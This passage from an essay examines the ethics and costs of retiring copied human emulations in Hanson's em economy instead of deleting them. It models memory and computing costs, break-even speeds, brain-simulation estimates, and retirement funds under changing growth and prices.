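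The child is a good model for some surplus ems and a poor one for others. An old worker has plans, friends and a long history, and might well object to deletion as the robot does. A spur usually has a living sibling and remembers agreeing to stop at the end of the day. Schwitzgebel and Garza's argument is about minds "with expectations of future life", and a spur made for one afternoon may have none. But the agreement was made before the split, by a mind that didn't yet know which of the two it would be. If the spur has changed its mind by evening, its memory of agreeing is a weak reason to delete it anyway, just as someone who promises to let a friend kill him tomorrow may take the promise back.

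An owner might also doubt that a copy is someone who can be owed anything. *Talk for Notre Dame, November 19* (2019), posted on Schwitzgebel's blog, conjectures that people will build machines of unclear moral status before they have a good theory of consciousness. If such machines deserve rights and people withhold them, assigning one a task and deleting it afterwards amounts to slavery and murder. Schwitzgebel and Garza recommend avoiding any act that would be heinous under a reasonable and widely held moral theory, and preferably not creating machines whose moral status is in doubt.

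For ems that already exist, slow retirement looks like a sensible precaution. It may waste some money on software that feels nothing, but that is a smaller risk than in another of their examples, where rescuers let five people die in a fire to save six robots that turn out not to be conscious. Archiving is also a precaution, but the copy gets nothing from it if nobody ever restarts it.

The strongest objection to retiring copies instead of deleting them grants that a deleted copy is conscious and loses something. The money that would keep a retiree running could instead pay for a new mind, which might enjoy its life more. Shulman observes that a consequentialist, who judges acts by their results, might endorse replacing one em with another that would realize more good. If the cost of a mind is proportional to its speed, the same money buys either mind the same amount of experienced time,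 so the new mind must be happier or more useful per experienced hour to justify the switch. In Hanson's economy it often would be more useful, because a worker earns back the cost of its hardware and a retiree doesn't, so over time the same money could support many workers.

This argument would justify too much. It would let Ana and Vijay kill their son and spend the money on a happier baby. Schwitzgebel and Garza point out that if our only duty is to maximize happiness, we might have to convert most of the solar system, ourselves included, into whatever produces pleasure most efficiently. Most philosophers reject this kind of simple maximizing. They can say that an existing mind has claims that a merely possible one lacks, so a retiree can be wronged in a way that a copy nobody makes can't.

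The argument also assumes that another copy adds as much value as a different person would. The physicist Kent (2019) questions this in *Replication Ethics* with a thought experiment. Someone can run one woman's simulated life many times, either on many computers at once or on one computer in sequence, or can run the lives of many different people. The computers are isolated and deterministic, so each repetition of the woman's life is identical and affects nothing outside. Kent asks whether N runs of her life are about N times as valuable as one run, or about as valuable as one. The answer matters in practice because copying one scan would probably be much cheaper than scanning N people.

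Working ems would diverge, so Kent's case is purer than anything in Hanson's economy, but it still causes trouble for an owner who wants to dismiss the loss of both spurs and retirees. If near-duplicates add little value, deleting a ten-minute spur destroys little. But a fresh copy from a template that already has a million running copies then adds little too, so it is a poor replacement for an old worker with 150 years of experience that no other copy shares. If every copy counts fully, the fresh copy is worth making, but the spur the owner deleted also counted fully.

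## What a slow mind costs to run

The case for slow retirement depends on a slow mind being cheap to run. A running mind needs processors to work out what each brain cell does next and memory to hold the state of the whole brain. Slowing the mind down reduces the processing it needs per hour, but the memory costs the same because the brain is still the same size. *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (2025) lists memory and processing speed as the main challenges for researchers simulating brain-sized networks.

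### The break-even speed

A short formula describes the bill:

cost per calendar hour = m + c × s

Here s is the mind's speed, c is the cost of an hour of computing at human speed, and m is the cost of holding the mind in memory for an hour. Both costs include the hardware's electricity, cooling and space.

Katja Grace, who helped Hanson with the figures for his book, explains his reasoning in *Time flies when robots rule the earth* (2015) using two emulated minds, Anna and Ben. If Anna runs twice as fast as Ben, she needs about twice as much computing power but about the same amount of memory. When computing power makes up most of a mind's cost, halving its speed nearly halves that cost. Once memory makes up most of the cost, halving the speed again saves almost nothing, so few minds would have a reason to go much slower.

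The two costs are equal when c × s = m, which gives

break-even speed = m / c

The "base" speed, in Hanson's term, is the speed at which computing and memory cost the same. If computing at human speed costs $100 an hour and memory costs ten cents an hour, the base speed is one-thousandth of human speed. A mind running at human speed then costs $100.10 an hour, and a mind at base speed costs 20 cents an hour. A mind running a thousand times slower than base speed costs just over ten cents an hour.

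Halving the speed saves half of the computing bill, or (c × s / 2) out of a total of (m + c × s). Dividing the hourly cost by the speed gives the cost of an hour as the mind lives it:

cost per experienced hour = c + m / s

| Speed, as a multiple of break-even | Cost per calendar hour | Saved by halving the speed | Cost per experienced hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 101m | 49.5% | 1.01c |
| 10 | 11m | 45% | 1.1c |
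| 1 | 2m | 25% | 2c |
| 1/10 | 1.1m | 4.5% | 11c |
| 1/100 | 1.01m | 0.5% | 101c |

A very slow mind therefore costs little per year but a lot per hour of experience. A mind running at one-hundredth of the break-even speed costs about half as much per year as one running at break-even, but it gets only a hundredth of the experience.

Archiving a mind in the same kind of memory still costs m. Running it at the break-even speed costs 2m, so the money needed to archive two minds could instead keep one running.

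The formula also changes the argument for spending a retiree's money on a new mind instead. That argument depends on the same money buying equal experienced time for either mind. This is nearly true well above the break-even speed, but below that speed a faster mind gets more experience for the money. Someone who cares only about total experience therefore has an extra reason not to fund the slowest retirees.

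### Hanson's estimate of the slowest speed

Hanson estimated that the slowest minds would run at between 10⁻¹⁴ (a hundred-trillionth) and 10⁻⁶ (a millionth) of human speed, with a middle estimate of 10⁻¹⁰ (a ten-billionth). He used 2015 prices as a guide to the distant future because memory and processing costs had been falling at roughly similar rates.

Grace doesn't show the arithmetic, and neither does Hanson in *The Ghosts Of Em*, but the prices her colleagues published at the time give nearly the same result. AI Impacts' *Costs of human-level hardware* measures computing in FLOPS, or arithmetic operations per second. If the hardware lasts five years, each FLOPS costs about 7 × 10⁻¹⁴ dollars an hour. The page's assumptions for memory are that a brain stores 10 to 100 terabytes on disks that cost $30 a terabyte and also last five years, which comes to 0.7 to 7 cents an hour.

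The number of FLOPS needed to emulate a brain depends on how much biological detail the model has to include. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* lists three estimates from Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's 2008 roadmap for brain emulation. Simulating a network of neurons that exchange electrical pulses, called spikes, would take 10¹⁸ FLOPS. Modeling the electrical behavior of the cells in detail would take 10²², and including their metabolism would take 10²⁵.

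With 100 terabytes of storage, 10¹⁸ FLOPS gives a break-even speed of 10⁻⁶, the top of Hanson's range. With 10²² FLOPS, the speed is 10⁻¹⁰, his middle estimate. The bottom of the range, 10⁻¹⁴, comes from 10²⁵ FLOPS and only 10 terabytes. If this is how he got his figures, nearly all of the uncertainty is about how much detail an emulation needs.

The same data are also consistent with much higher break-even speeds. AI Impacts' lowest computing estimate is $2 an hour, and at that price a mind on seven cents' worth of disk would break even at about 1/30 of human speed. The project also rated computers by how quickly they move data between connected points, which may be a better test of a machine that has to pass signals around a brain. On that measure, *Cost of human-level information storage* puts storage at between a twenty-millionth and a seventy-thousandth of the cost of computing. Even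 the lower figure is hundreds of times Hanson's middle estimate.

One commenter on Overcoming Bias complained that guesses with a margin of error of a million are closer to philosophy than to science. Hanson's range is even wider, with ends that differ by a factor of a hundred million. A retiree couldn't use such a rough estimate to choose a speed, but it can still help show whether retirement would be cheap compared with working, because the gap between the two costs is also enormous.

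### Newer estimates of the computing a brain needs

In a 2020 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith estimated the brain's computing power. His median estimate for one type of brain model was about 10¹⁵ FLOPS. He thought it less than 10 percent likely that matching the brain's task performance requires more than 10²¹ FLOPS.

Zanichelli and colleagues give several estimates of the computation needed to simulate a single neuron, which can be multiplied up to a whole brain. The simplest common model treats a neuron as a circuit that gathers charge, slowly leaks it, and fires when the charge passes a threshold. It takes 4 to 40 operations per millisecond. For 86 billion neurons, that is 3 × 10¹⁴ to 3 × 10¹⁵ FLOPS, which is consistent with Carlsmith's median, although simulating the synapses (the connections between neurons) would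 add to the total. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which tracks the flow of ions through the cell's membrane, can take more than a thousand operations per millisecond, or around 10¹⁷ FLOPS for a brain.

| Estimate of the computing needed | FLOPS | Cost of an hour at human speed, 2015 prices | Break-even speed with 100 terabytes on disk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith's median for one type of model | 10¹⁵ | $70 | 10⁻³ |
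| Sandberg and Bostrom, spiking network | 10¹⁸ | $70,000 | 10⁻⁶ |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, detailed electrical behavior | 10²² | $700 million | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, metabolism included | 10²⁵ | $700 billion | 10⁻¹³ |

If Carlsmith's median is right for an emulation, the slowest speed worth paying for is about ten million times higher than Hanson's middle estimate. In 1994 Hanson assumed, as an example, that a brain model needs 10¹⁵ instructions per second and 10¹⁵ bits (125 terabytes) of fast memory. At 2015 disk prices, and counting each instruction as one operation, those figures also give a break-even speed of about one-thousandth of human speed.

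Carlsmith, however, estimated how much computing is enough to match what a brain can do, whereas an em has to behave as one particular person would, which may take more detail. Zanichelli and colleagues think that only experiments can settle how much, so the higher estimates remain possible. Even if those estimates are right, they hardly affect the minimum cost of retirement, m, which doesn't depend on computing. At 2015 disk prices, storing 10 to 100 terabytes costs between $60 and $600 a year. The $10 a month ($120 a year) that Schwitzgebel and Garza's imaginary owner begrudged his robot falls within that range.

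### How much memory a mind takes up

The floor depends on how much memory a mind takes up. In a 2012 article, the journalist Forrest Wickman found that most computational neuroscientists estimated 10 to 100 terabytes, though guesses ran from 1 to 2,500. AI Impacts' *Information storage in the brain* explains that such figures assume one byte per synapse. It adds that a synapse might hold more or less than a byte, that some synapses don't seem to store information, and that the brain may store some information elsewhere. AI Impacts' own synapse count would give 180 to 320 terabytes, but it keeps the lower range because that was the common view.

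Later measurements have changed this storage estimate less than the headlines suggest. In a press release, the Salk Institute (2024) announced that the brain can store ten times more information than scientists had thought. According to Neuroscience News, the study found that synapses come in 24 distinguishable strengths and each hold between 4.1 and 4.6 bits, which is ten times what older techniques had found but only a little over half a byte. Multiplying that by AI Impacts' synapse count gives roughly 90 to 180 terabytes. An earlier Salk study had produced a higher figure, which Scientific American's *New Estimate Boosts the Human Brain's Memory Capacity 10-Fold* reported as around a quadrillion bytes, or 1,000 terabytes.

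A program may need far more memory than the brain's information would fill. For each synapse, it usually has to record which neuron the connection leads to, how strong it is and how long a signal takes to cross it. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. The model takes up so much memory that it needs at least 4,608 of the machine's nodes, the separate computers that make it up. Each node has 576 gigabytes, so together they have nearly 2,700 terabytes, or about 27 bytes per synapse. Some of that memory may have been unused, but if an em needed as much, its floor would be 27 times higher than with 100 terabytes.

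The simulation also partly tests the claim that cost is proportional to speed. Using four times as many nodes made the whole-brain model about 3.8 times as fast. A quarter-size model kept 90 percent of the ideal speedup when the number of nodes rose sixteenfold. A half-size model kept only 71 percent over an eightfold increase, because the nodes spent too much time waiting for each other's signals. Cost was therefore close to proportional to speed over a factor of sixteen at best, whereas Hanson expects it to be proportional over a factor of at least a trillion.

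Saving money by running a mind slowly is harder on such a machine, because each node contains both processors and memory. A user who is willing to run the model more slowly can't rent fewer than 4,608 nodes, because the brain won't fit in their memory. Hanson's slow retirees would need machines with much more memory per processor, or many of them would have to take turns on the same processors. The book assumes that ems change speed by changing hardware, so a retiring worker could move to a machine of this kind.

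Hanson's estimate also depends on the kind of memory. AI Impacts priced disks, and Hanson objected when a reader of Overcoming Bias linked to a graph of memory and processing that showed RAM instead. RAM, the fast working memory that processors use while a program runs, costs much more per terabyte than disk. A mind kept in RAM all the time would have a much higher m, and its break-even speed would rise in proportion.

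In an unfavorable case, an em needs 2,700 terabytes, RAM costs a hundred times as much as disk, and Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOPS is enough. At 2015 disk prices, m would be about $180 an hour and c would be $70, so the break-even speed would be more than twice human speed, and slowing the em below human speed would save little. Holding it in memory would cost about $1.6 million a year, compared with $600 or less for Hanson's minds on disk.

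But a worker at speed 1,000 would cost $70,000 an hour in processing, so the retiree's minimum cost would be less than 0.3 percent of the worker's. Under any of these estimates, slow retirement looks cheap compared with working. In the unfavorable case, though, it is a few hundred times cheaper rather than trillions of times, which would matter to a retiree with modest savings.

### Sharing memory between siblings

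Copies of the same mind could share memory, as copies of ordinary programs already do. When a program makes a copy of itself, both copies use the same stored data, and the operating system makes a separate version of a piece of data only when one of them changes it.

If N sibling minds share part of their memory and each keeps the rest private, the cost per mind is

m per mind = shared part / N + private part

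If 1,000 siblings have 99 percent of their brain state in common, each pays for its own 1 percent plus a thousandth of the common part, which cuts its memory bill by a factor of about 90.

Nobody knows how much of an em's brain state would stay the same. Every neuron's activity changes constantly, but it is a small part of the total state because there are more than a thousand synapses for each neuron. The answer therefore depends mainly on how many synapses change as the mind learns. If each day's experience slightly altered most of them, siblings would soon have little exactly in common, and sharing would work only if the software could ignore tiny differences. Feng and colleagues' model can't be used to estimate how many would change, because its synapses are fixed.

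Slow running does help the siblings stay alike, since retirees gain little new experience. At one-thousandth of human speed, a calendar century brings only about 36 days of it. Two spurs that retired an hour after splitting could share most of their memory for a very long time, unless learning changes synapses quickly, while two old workers with a century of separate experience would share much less. The cheapest minds to retire would therefore be near-duplicates, which on some views lose the least through deletion.

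Feng and colleagues cut memory use to 65 percent of the original with a more compact index, which leaves out entries for neurons that have no connections on a given part of the machine. They then stopped storing the synapses and had the program recreate each one from a short formula whenever a signal reaches it, which brought memory use down to 21.8 percent. They measured these savings on a model of 0.78 percent of the brain.

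Recreating synapses instead of storing them uses less memory but more processing. This would suit a slow mind very well, because it needs memory all the time, while its processing needs are proportional to its speed. However, the method works because the program generated those synapses at random and never alters them. A person's synapses are shaped by their life, and nobody has a formula that could recreate them. The compact index might still work for an em, since it depends only on how sparsely the brain is connected.

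### Living on disk and running in bursts

A mind that wakes for one minute a year could stay on disk the rest of the time, so its owner would pay for RAM only during the burst. Here s is the mind's average speed. Let d be the hourly cost of the disk, M the hourly cost of the RAM, w the speed during a burst, n the number of bursts per hour (usually a tiny fraction), and L the cost of loading and saving the mind once. The mind is then running for only s / w of the time, so

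cost per calendar hour = d + (c + M / w) × s + n × L

Running fast during the burst makes M / w small. In the unfavorable case, where RAM costs $180 an hour, bursts at speed 1,000 add 18 cents of RAM to the $70 that processing costs per experienced hour. The floor drops from $180 an hour to the $1.80 that the disk costs, plus the cost of loading.

Loading and saving take up a larger share of machine time when each burst is shorter. On LineShine, a node's network connection could fill the node's memory in about three seconds if the disks could supply data that fast, so loading and saving would take at least six seconds. For a mind that runs for one minute a year, this adds at least a tenth to the time it occupies the machine. A mind that averages a millionth of human speed has only about 32 seconds of experience a year. At 1,000 times human speed, it could live through them in about a thirtieth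 of a second, and loading and saving would take nearly 200 times as long as running.

The owner could make the bursts longer and rarer, which would lengthen delays, or run them on a slower machine that costs less per second but occupies RAM for longer.

Saving a running program and restarting it later is routine, as when a laptop hibernates, but it adds time on a large machine. In Feng and colleagues' largest run, the main computation took about 49 minutes, and including the time to start and finish lowered the measured efficiency from 91 to 77 percent. Nobody has saved and restarted a human emulation, but any software that can copy an em should also be able to write its state to disk. Burst running therefore needs fewer new inventions than shared memory does, and it is the most plausible way to approach the disk prices Hanson used.

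### Reversible computing

Hanson also expects ems to use reversible chips, which can waste less energy per step when they run more slowly. An ordinary chip discards information at almost every step, which turns some energy into heat. A reversible chip keeps enough information to undo its steps. If it also switches its circuits gradually, the energy it loses per step falls roughly in proportion to its speed.

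Slower chips do less work for the same rent, so going as slowly as possible isn't the cheapest choice. Let R be the hourly rent of a chip, v the number of steps it takes per hour, and k × v the cost of the energy lost in each step. Then

cost per step = R / v + k × v

This cost is lowest when the two terms are equal, at v = √(R / k), which is why Hanson expects ems on such hardware to spend about as much on renting it as on energy and cooling.

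This best pace for a chip is the same whether it runs a worker or a retiree. A mind that wants to run at half speed would do best to rent half as many chips and run each at that pace, which would halve its computing bill, as before. Reversible hardware would therefore lower c for every em, but it wouldn't give slow minds an extra discount.

A retiree might have to rent more processors than it needed, as it would on a machine like LineShine, where they come with the memory. It could then save on energy by spreading its work over all of them and running each one slowly. Halving the pace would cut the energy used per hour to a quarter, because each processor would take half as many steps and lose half as much energy on each.

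Engineers have built small test chips on this principle, but nobody has run a brain-sized model on one. The book's claim that ems would use much less energy than human brains at the same speed is therefore a conjecture about future hardware. Even if it is right, cheaper computing wouldn't lower the minimum cost, because the retiree would still have to pay for memory. The break-even speed, m / c, would rise as c fell, so the same 2m would buy a faster life.

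## How retirement is paid for, and what happens when prices and returns change

A retiree has no wage, so the money for its memory and computing has to come from elsewhere for as long as it runs. Hanson told io9 that the main obstacles to an indefinite retirement would be low interest rates and civilization-wide upheavals such as wars and revolutions. Interest rates matter because the obvious way to pay for such a retirement is to invest a sum of money and live on the return.

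### How large the fund must be

Let K be the sum invested and r the return it earns each month, as a fraction of K. A mind at speed s costs m + c × s to run, where m now stands for a month of memory and c for a month of computing at human speed. If prices hold steady, the fund lasts forever as long as the return covers the bill:

r × K = m + c × s

Hardware may also get cheaper. If the running cost falls by a fraction d each month, the retiree can let its fund shrink by the same fraction and spend that money too. Its monthly budget is then (r + d) × K, so the fund it needs is

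K = (m + c × s) / (r + d)

If running costs rise, d is negative, and the retiree must reinvest part of its return so that the fund grows as fast as those costs. This works only if r + d is above zero. If costs rise by 6 percent a year and investments earn 5 percent, no fund is large enough to last forever.

Hanson estimates that the present economy doubles every 15 years. A return equal to that growth would be about 4.6 percent a year. If prices stayed steady, a retiree's fund would need to hold nearly 22 years of running costs. If running costs also halved every three years, about three and a half years of costs at the starting price would be enough. In a slow-growing economy, cheaper computers can help a retiree far more than investment returns.

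Cheaper hardware helps retired ems more than working ones. Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* models an economy in which machines raise human wages at first by making people more productive, but can later take over jobs and push wages down as fast as computer prices. An em's wage would fall with the cost of its hardware in much the same way, leaving the em no better off. A retiree that saved before the fall keeps its savings while its running costs drop.

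### Returns in a fast-growing economy

The worked examples from here on are new calculations that apply the formula to Hanson's estimates of growth and speed. They assume that investments earn a return equal to the economy's growth rate. Unless stated otherwise, they also hold prices constant and leave out the cost of memory.

With monthly doubling, r is about 0.69 a month. (Money earning 69 percent a month, compounded continuously, doubles in a month.) The fund for a retirement at human speed is then c / 0.69, or about 1.44 months of the retiree's running cost. A worker at speed 1,000 costs a thousand times as much to run, so the fund is about 0.14 percent of the worker's monthly cost. That would pay for the worker's hardware for a little over an hour of calendar time, in which the worker experiences about 44 days. Over a career of one subjective century, the worker would need to save about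 0.12 percent of what it spends on hardware.

That is a tiny amount, but a fast worker would see little reason to save it. In 1994 Hanson pointed out that interest rates would seem smaller to a fast upload, which makes investing less attractive. A worker at speed 1,000 waits 83 experienced years for its money to double, a return of about 0.8 percent per experienced year. Hanson also imagined some copies starting out in debt, with lenders paying for a new copy's brain and body and recovering the money from its wages. Someone else may therefore have to save for the worker. Hanson suggested to io9 that the worker's clan, all the copies made from one original human, might invest on its members' behalf.

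The assumption that returns match growth has some support in past data. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) show that real (after-inflation) interest rates have historically correlated with future growth. The usual explanation is that people who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save now, so borrowers must offer higher rates. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *AGI cannot be predicted from real interest rates* notes that this explanation holds only if extra consumption is worth less to people as they consume more. The commenter expects that to be true in a growth acceleration, but still considers it a weak point in inferring investors' beliefs from interest rates alone.

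The explanation doesn't fit ems well. A typical em's wage stays close to the cost of its hardware no matter how fast the economy grows, because growth adds ems without making each one richer. An em that expects to be just as poor next month has no special reason to demand a high return on its savings.

A better reason to expect high returns is that the em economy grows by building more factories and computers, paid for largely by the returns on existing ones. If owners reinvest 80 percent of their returns and their wealth grows by 69 percent a month, returns must be about 87 percent a month. If they reinvest everything, returns equal growth. By this argument, the assumption is slightly cautious, at least before taxes and fund managers' fees.

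### A levy on spurs

A spur has only the money its maker gives it, so a clan, a firm or a government could require every maker to pay a fixed share of the spur's running cost into a retirement fund.

Eight hours of a spur's experience costs the same as eight hours of computing at human speed, however fast the spur works. A 1 percent levy on that cost would put enough money into the fund to buy 4.8 minutes of experience. If the fund doubles every month, it earns about 0.095 percent an hour, so the levy would keep the spur running indefinitely at about 1/13,000 of human speed. If the maker set aside as much as the whole job cost, the spur could run at about 1/130 of human speed.

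Even with the larger sum, where the money set aside for a spur's retirement equals the cost of its work, the spur costs the equivalent of 16 hours of hardware, compared with 24 for a worker who does the same job and then rests.

The retirees wouldn't crowd out the workers either, even though new ones arrive every day and none ever leave. If the workforce doubles every month, all the levies ever paid add up to only 1.44 months of levies at the current rate. A return of 69 percent a month on that total equals what makers are currently paying in, so with a levy of 1 percent, all the retired spurs together would use 1 percent as much computing as the working ones.

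A government that imposed the levy would have to deal with evasion. Hanson told io9 that the further a minimum wage rose above the market wage, the more eagerly businesspeople would evade it with hidden copies of themselves. A 1 percent levy would give them little reason to do this, but a 100 percent levy would double the cost of a spur and make hidden copies very tempting.

Memory is a bigger difficulty, because the levy must cover storing the spur's brain state before it can pay for any speed. If the break-even speed is a millionth of human speed, as it was for a spiking network at 2015 disk prices, memory takes just over 1 percent of the fund's income. But if Carlsmith's median estimate of the computing needed is right, the break-even speed is about a thousandth of human speed, and storing the spur on disk costs 13 times what the 1 percent levy brings in. The levy would have to be about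 13 percent to store the spur and 26 percent to also run it at a thousandth of human speed.

In the unfavorable case, where an em needs 2,700 terabytes, retiring a spur would take a fund more than three times the cost of its whole job, even if it ran in bursts from disk. An old worker could still retire easily, because even keeping it in RAM all the time would take a fund of about 0.4 percent of one month's working cost. Cheap memory matters much more to spurs than to workers with long careers. If sharing memory among sibling spurs cut Carlsmith's figure for the memory bill by a factor of about 90, the 1 percent levy would again be enough, and would pay for a speed of about 1/15,000.

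Retiring a spur also means moving it off the working machine. At speed 1,000, an eight-hour job takes less than 29 seconds of calendar time, so a 1 percent levy covers about 0.3 seconds. On LineShine, the Shenzhen supercomputer, copying out the contents of memory would take about three seconds, ten times as long as the levy covers. Faster connections might solve this, or the machine could copy out the unchanging parts of the brain while the spur was still working.

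These funds are also too small to manage individually, since a human-like manager would use 4.8 minutes of hardware just reading the paperwork. They would have to be pooled by the million. In his book, Hanson expects clans to act as units of finance and liability, so a clan might promise its spurs a certain speed and hold the investments itself.

The clan could also store a spur and leave the levy invested, in which case the fund doubles every month. After just under 14 months, the original 1 percent would have grown enough to run the spur at human speed indefinitely. The spur wouldn't notice the wait, because it wouldn't be running. This depends on growth continuing at the same pace for 14 months, in an era that Hanson thinks might last only a year or two.

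### When growth slows

A fund that holds its value but earns a lower return has less to spend. If the economy slows from doubling every month to doubling every year, the return falls to a twelfth, and so does the speed the fund can support. If the doubling time lengthens to 15 years, both fall to 1/180 of their original levels.

| Economy doubles every | Return per month | Fund needed for human speed | Speed paid for by the fund that bought human speed at monthly doubling | Speed paid for by a 1% levy on an eight-hour spur |
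|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month | 69% | 1.44 months of running cost | 1 | 1/13,000 |
| Year | 5.8% | 17 months | 1/12 | 1/160,000 |
| 15 years | 0.39% | 260 months | 1/180 | 1/2,400,000 |

If Caplan is right that ems wouldn't even double the world's growth rate, retirees would start out in conditions close to those in the bottom row. With a doubling time of seven and a half years, a retiree would need a fund worth nearly 11 years of running costs to run at human speed, and the 1 percent levy would pay for less than a millionth of that speed.

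If economic growth slows, the slowest retirees may have to stop running altogether. Suppose the break-even speed is a millionth. When the economy doubles every 15 years, the spur's fund earns less than half of what its memory costs, so the spur has to spend its capital. If it stopped running and paid only for storage, the money would last about 12 years.

The table is too gloomy about faster retirees, because it holds hardware rents fixed while returns fall. When anyone can build more computers, competition keeps the rent of a machine close to what it costs its owner. The owner has to recover the return that the same money could have earned elsewhere, plus wear. For a machine with a price P that wears out evenly over five years,

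monthly rent = P × (r + 1/60)

When the economy doubles every month, the monthly rent is about 71 percent of the price. When it doubles once a year, the monthly rent is about 7 percent. Slower growth therefore reduces the retiree's income, but it also reduces a large part of its expenses.

Rent is only about half of the bill on the reversible hardware that Hanson expects. If energy and cooling cost the same as before the slowdown, the bill falls by nearly half. A retiree that had been running at human speed would then drop to about 1/7 of that speed instead of 1/12, or to about 1/93 instead of 1/180 if the doubling time rose to 15 years. Power plants and cooling pipes are also capital, so their cost should fall somewhat.

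A retiree could protect itself further by buying its computer. With monthly doubling, a fund big enough to pay the rent forever is only about 2 percent larger than the price of the machine. A retiree that bought the machine at that point would owe no rent if returns fell, though it would still have to pay for energy and eventually for a replacement.

The other protection is to save before the slowdown. A retiree that reinvests its whole return during monthly doubling has 12 times as much money after about three and a half months, and 180 times as much after seven and a half. If it stays in storage for the full seven and a half months, it can then run at its originally planned speed even if growth falls back to today's rate. The difficulty is knowing in advance that monthly doubling will last that long.

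### Land, power and distance

When something a computer needs is in fixed supply, manufacturing cost no longer sets the rent. If a city has room, power or cooling for only so many machines, whoever controls the scarce resource can charge what the highest bidder will pay. A worker can usually outbid a retiree, because the worker earns a wage from using its computer and the retiree does not. The retiree then has to pay what its space would be worth to a worker, or leave.

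Land is especially dangerous for a fund meant to last forever, because land rent can grow along with the economy. Suppose land makes up 1 percent of a retiree's bill and its rent doubles every month. After seven months, land alone costs more than the whole original bill. For land, d is −0.69, so if returns only match growth, r + d is zero. The retiree would need returns higher than growth, which it would get if other owners spent some of their profits instead of reinvesting them all. Otherwise it would have to avoid scarce land.

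Slow minds have more choice than fast ones about where to run. Ems can meet comfortably in virtual reality as long as the signal delay between them is shorter than their reaction time, and Hanson estimates that minds running at 1,000 times human speed must be within 15 kilometers of each other. Slower minds have longer reaction times, so the limit is about 15,000 kilometers at human speed. A mind at three-quarters of human speed or less could meet a friend of the same speed anywhere on Earth. At a thousandth of human speed, the limit is 15 million kilometers, about 39 times the distance to the Moon.

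Hanson's ems crowd together because their work requires it. *Fast Em Bosses*, on Overcoming Bias, explains that for any distance between conversation partners there is a mental speed above which the delay becomes noticeable and disruptive. A retiree with no colleagues doesn't need to pay for a central location. *Em City By Combo Auction*, also on Overcoming Bias, suggests that tenants in city centers would pay a huge premium for speed, density and bandwidth. The centers might need molten salt to carry away the heat, while water would be enough farther out and air at the periphery. Hanson's book also puts the newest hardware designs in the centers, so retirees could perhaps live on older machines that workers no longer want, which would use more energy per step but run few steps in a given time for a slow mind.

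It isn't clear how long the outskirts would stay cheap. In the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Q&A with Robin Hanson*, Hanson expects ems to gather in a few very dense cities and leave the rest of the Earth to humans, "at least for a while". If those cities covered a thousandth of the land and doubled in area every month, they would cover all of it in ten months. They would probably spread more slowly, since cities can also grow taller and denser, but they might still reach a retiree who moved to the countryside at the start of the era before the era ended.

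Humans would be better placed than slow retirees to cope with changes in prices and returns. A summary of Hanson's chapter on ordinary humans lists interest rates and land rents among the outside changes that would drive human life during the em era, since humans would experience only days while a typical em experiences years. Slow retirees would be just as exposed to these changes, but humans start out owning the real estate, while a retired spur owns at most a share in a fund.

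High land prices threaten slow retirees more than high electricity prices do. A mind that runs more slowly uses almost proportionally less electricity, but its memory takes up the same space at any speed. Retirees could stay in a city that is short of power by slowing down, but if the city were short of room, they would have to move to cheaper storage or a cheaper place.

### When memory and processor prices part

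In estimating the slowest speed worth paying for, Hanson assumes that memory and computing will keep getting cheaper at similar rates. In *The Ghosts Of Em*, he wrote that the ratio of their costs apparently hadn't changed much over four decades.

Small differences in the rate of decline compound over such periods. If computing became 30 percent cheaper every year and memory only 20 percent cheaper, the ratio of memory prices to computing prices would rise by about 14 percent a year. After 40 years, both that ratio and the slowest speed worth paying for would be roughly 200 times higher. This change is small compared with the width of Hanson's range, but it would matter to someone who had already chosen and funded a speed.

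Prices can also diverge suddenly. A shortage of memory chips that began in late 2025 raised their price steeply within months, largely because companies building AI data centers were buying so many. One shortage can't overturn a four-decade record, and Hanson's estimate used disks rather than RAM chips, but a retiree would have to survive shocks of this kind.

A rise in memory prices raises a retiree's bill proportionally more the slower it runs. Suppose memory triples in price and computing stays the same. A mind running at 100 times the break-even speed, where memory and computing cost the same, pays 2 percent more. At the break-even speed the bill doubles, and at a hundredth of that speed it nearly triples. The slowest minds chose their speed because it was the cheapest, and slowing down further would save them almost nothing.

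A fund can allow for this by treating the two costs separately. If memory gets cheaper at a rate d₁ and computing at a rate d₂,

K = m / (r + d₁) + (c × s) / (r + d₂)

Each part has to meet the condition on its own. If the price of memory kept rising faster than investments grew, no sum would be enough to keep the mind in storage indefinitely, however cheap computing became. With monthly doubling and returns of 69 percent a month, a price would have to rise extraordinarily fast to outpace returns. At a return of 4.6 percent a year, a long stretch of ordinary shortages could be enough.

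### Egan's market in computing power

A reader of *The Ghosts Of Em* told Hanson that Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* (1994) deals with this problem of unemployable ems. The novel's emulated people, called Copies, buy their processing on a world market, and even the richest run about 17 times slower than living humans. They compete with other customers for the same computers, so the price rises for everyone when a huge weather-control project begins buying processing power.

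Hanson's retirees mostly face gradual changes in growth and rent, while Egan's Copies face a sudden price rise caused by an unrelated buyer. This can happen even when their investments are doing well.

Suppose a retiree has just enough money to run at human speed forever in an economy that doubles every month, and the price of computing then doubles for one month. If the retiree slows to half speed for that month, its fund does not shrink. If it stays at human speed, the fund runs out at the end of the month, because it held only 1.44 months of running costs at the old price. High returns make a retirement cheap to fund, but the fund is then so small that it offers almost no cushion.

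A larger fund or a different kind of investment would help. In 1994 Hanson advised people worried about uploads to diversify, suggesting mutual funds and real estate among other things. Diversifying protects a Copy if one company or industry does badly, but not if computing becomes expensive compared with everything else. Shares in computers would do better in that case, since their income would rise along with the Copy's bill. A Copy that owned its own machine wouldn't have to buy computing on the market, though it might be tempted to rent the machine to the weather project and pause itself until the price fell.

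The shock would probably pass sooner in Hanson's economy than in Egan's. Factories that can double their output in a month would soon supply the extra computers, unless the shortage was of land or power. A month-long price rise would last 44 minutes for a retiree running at a thousandth of human speed, and under three seconds for one at a millionth. A mind that slow couldn't read the news and decide what to do before its money was gone. Before slowing down, the retiree would have to leave its fund a standing instruction to cut the retiree's speed further whenever the price of computing rose.

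## Whether a slow retiree's money and hardware stay safe

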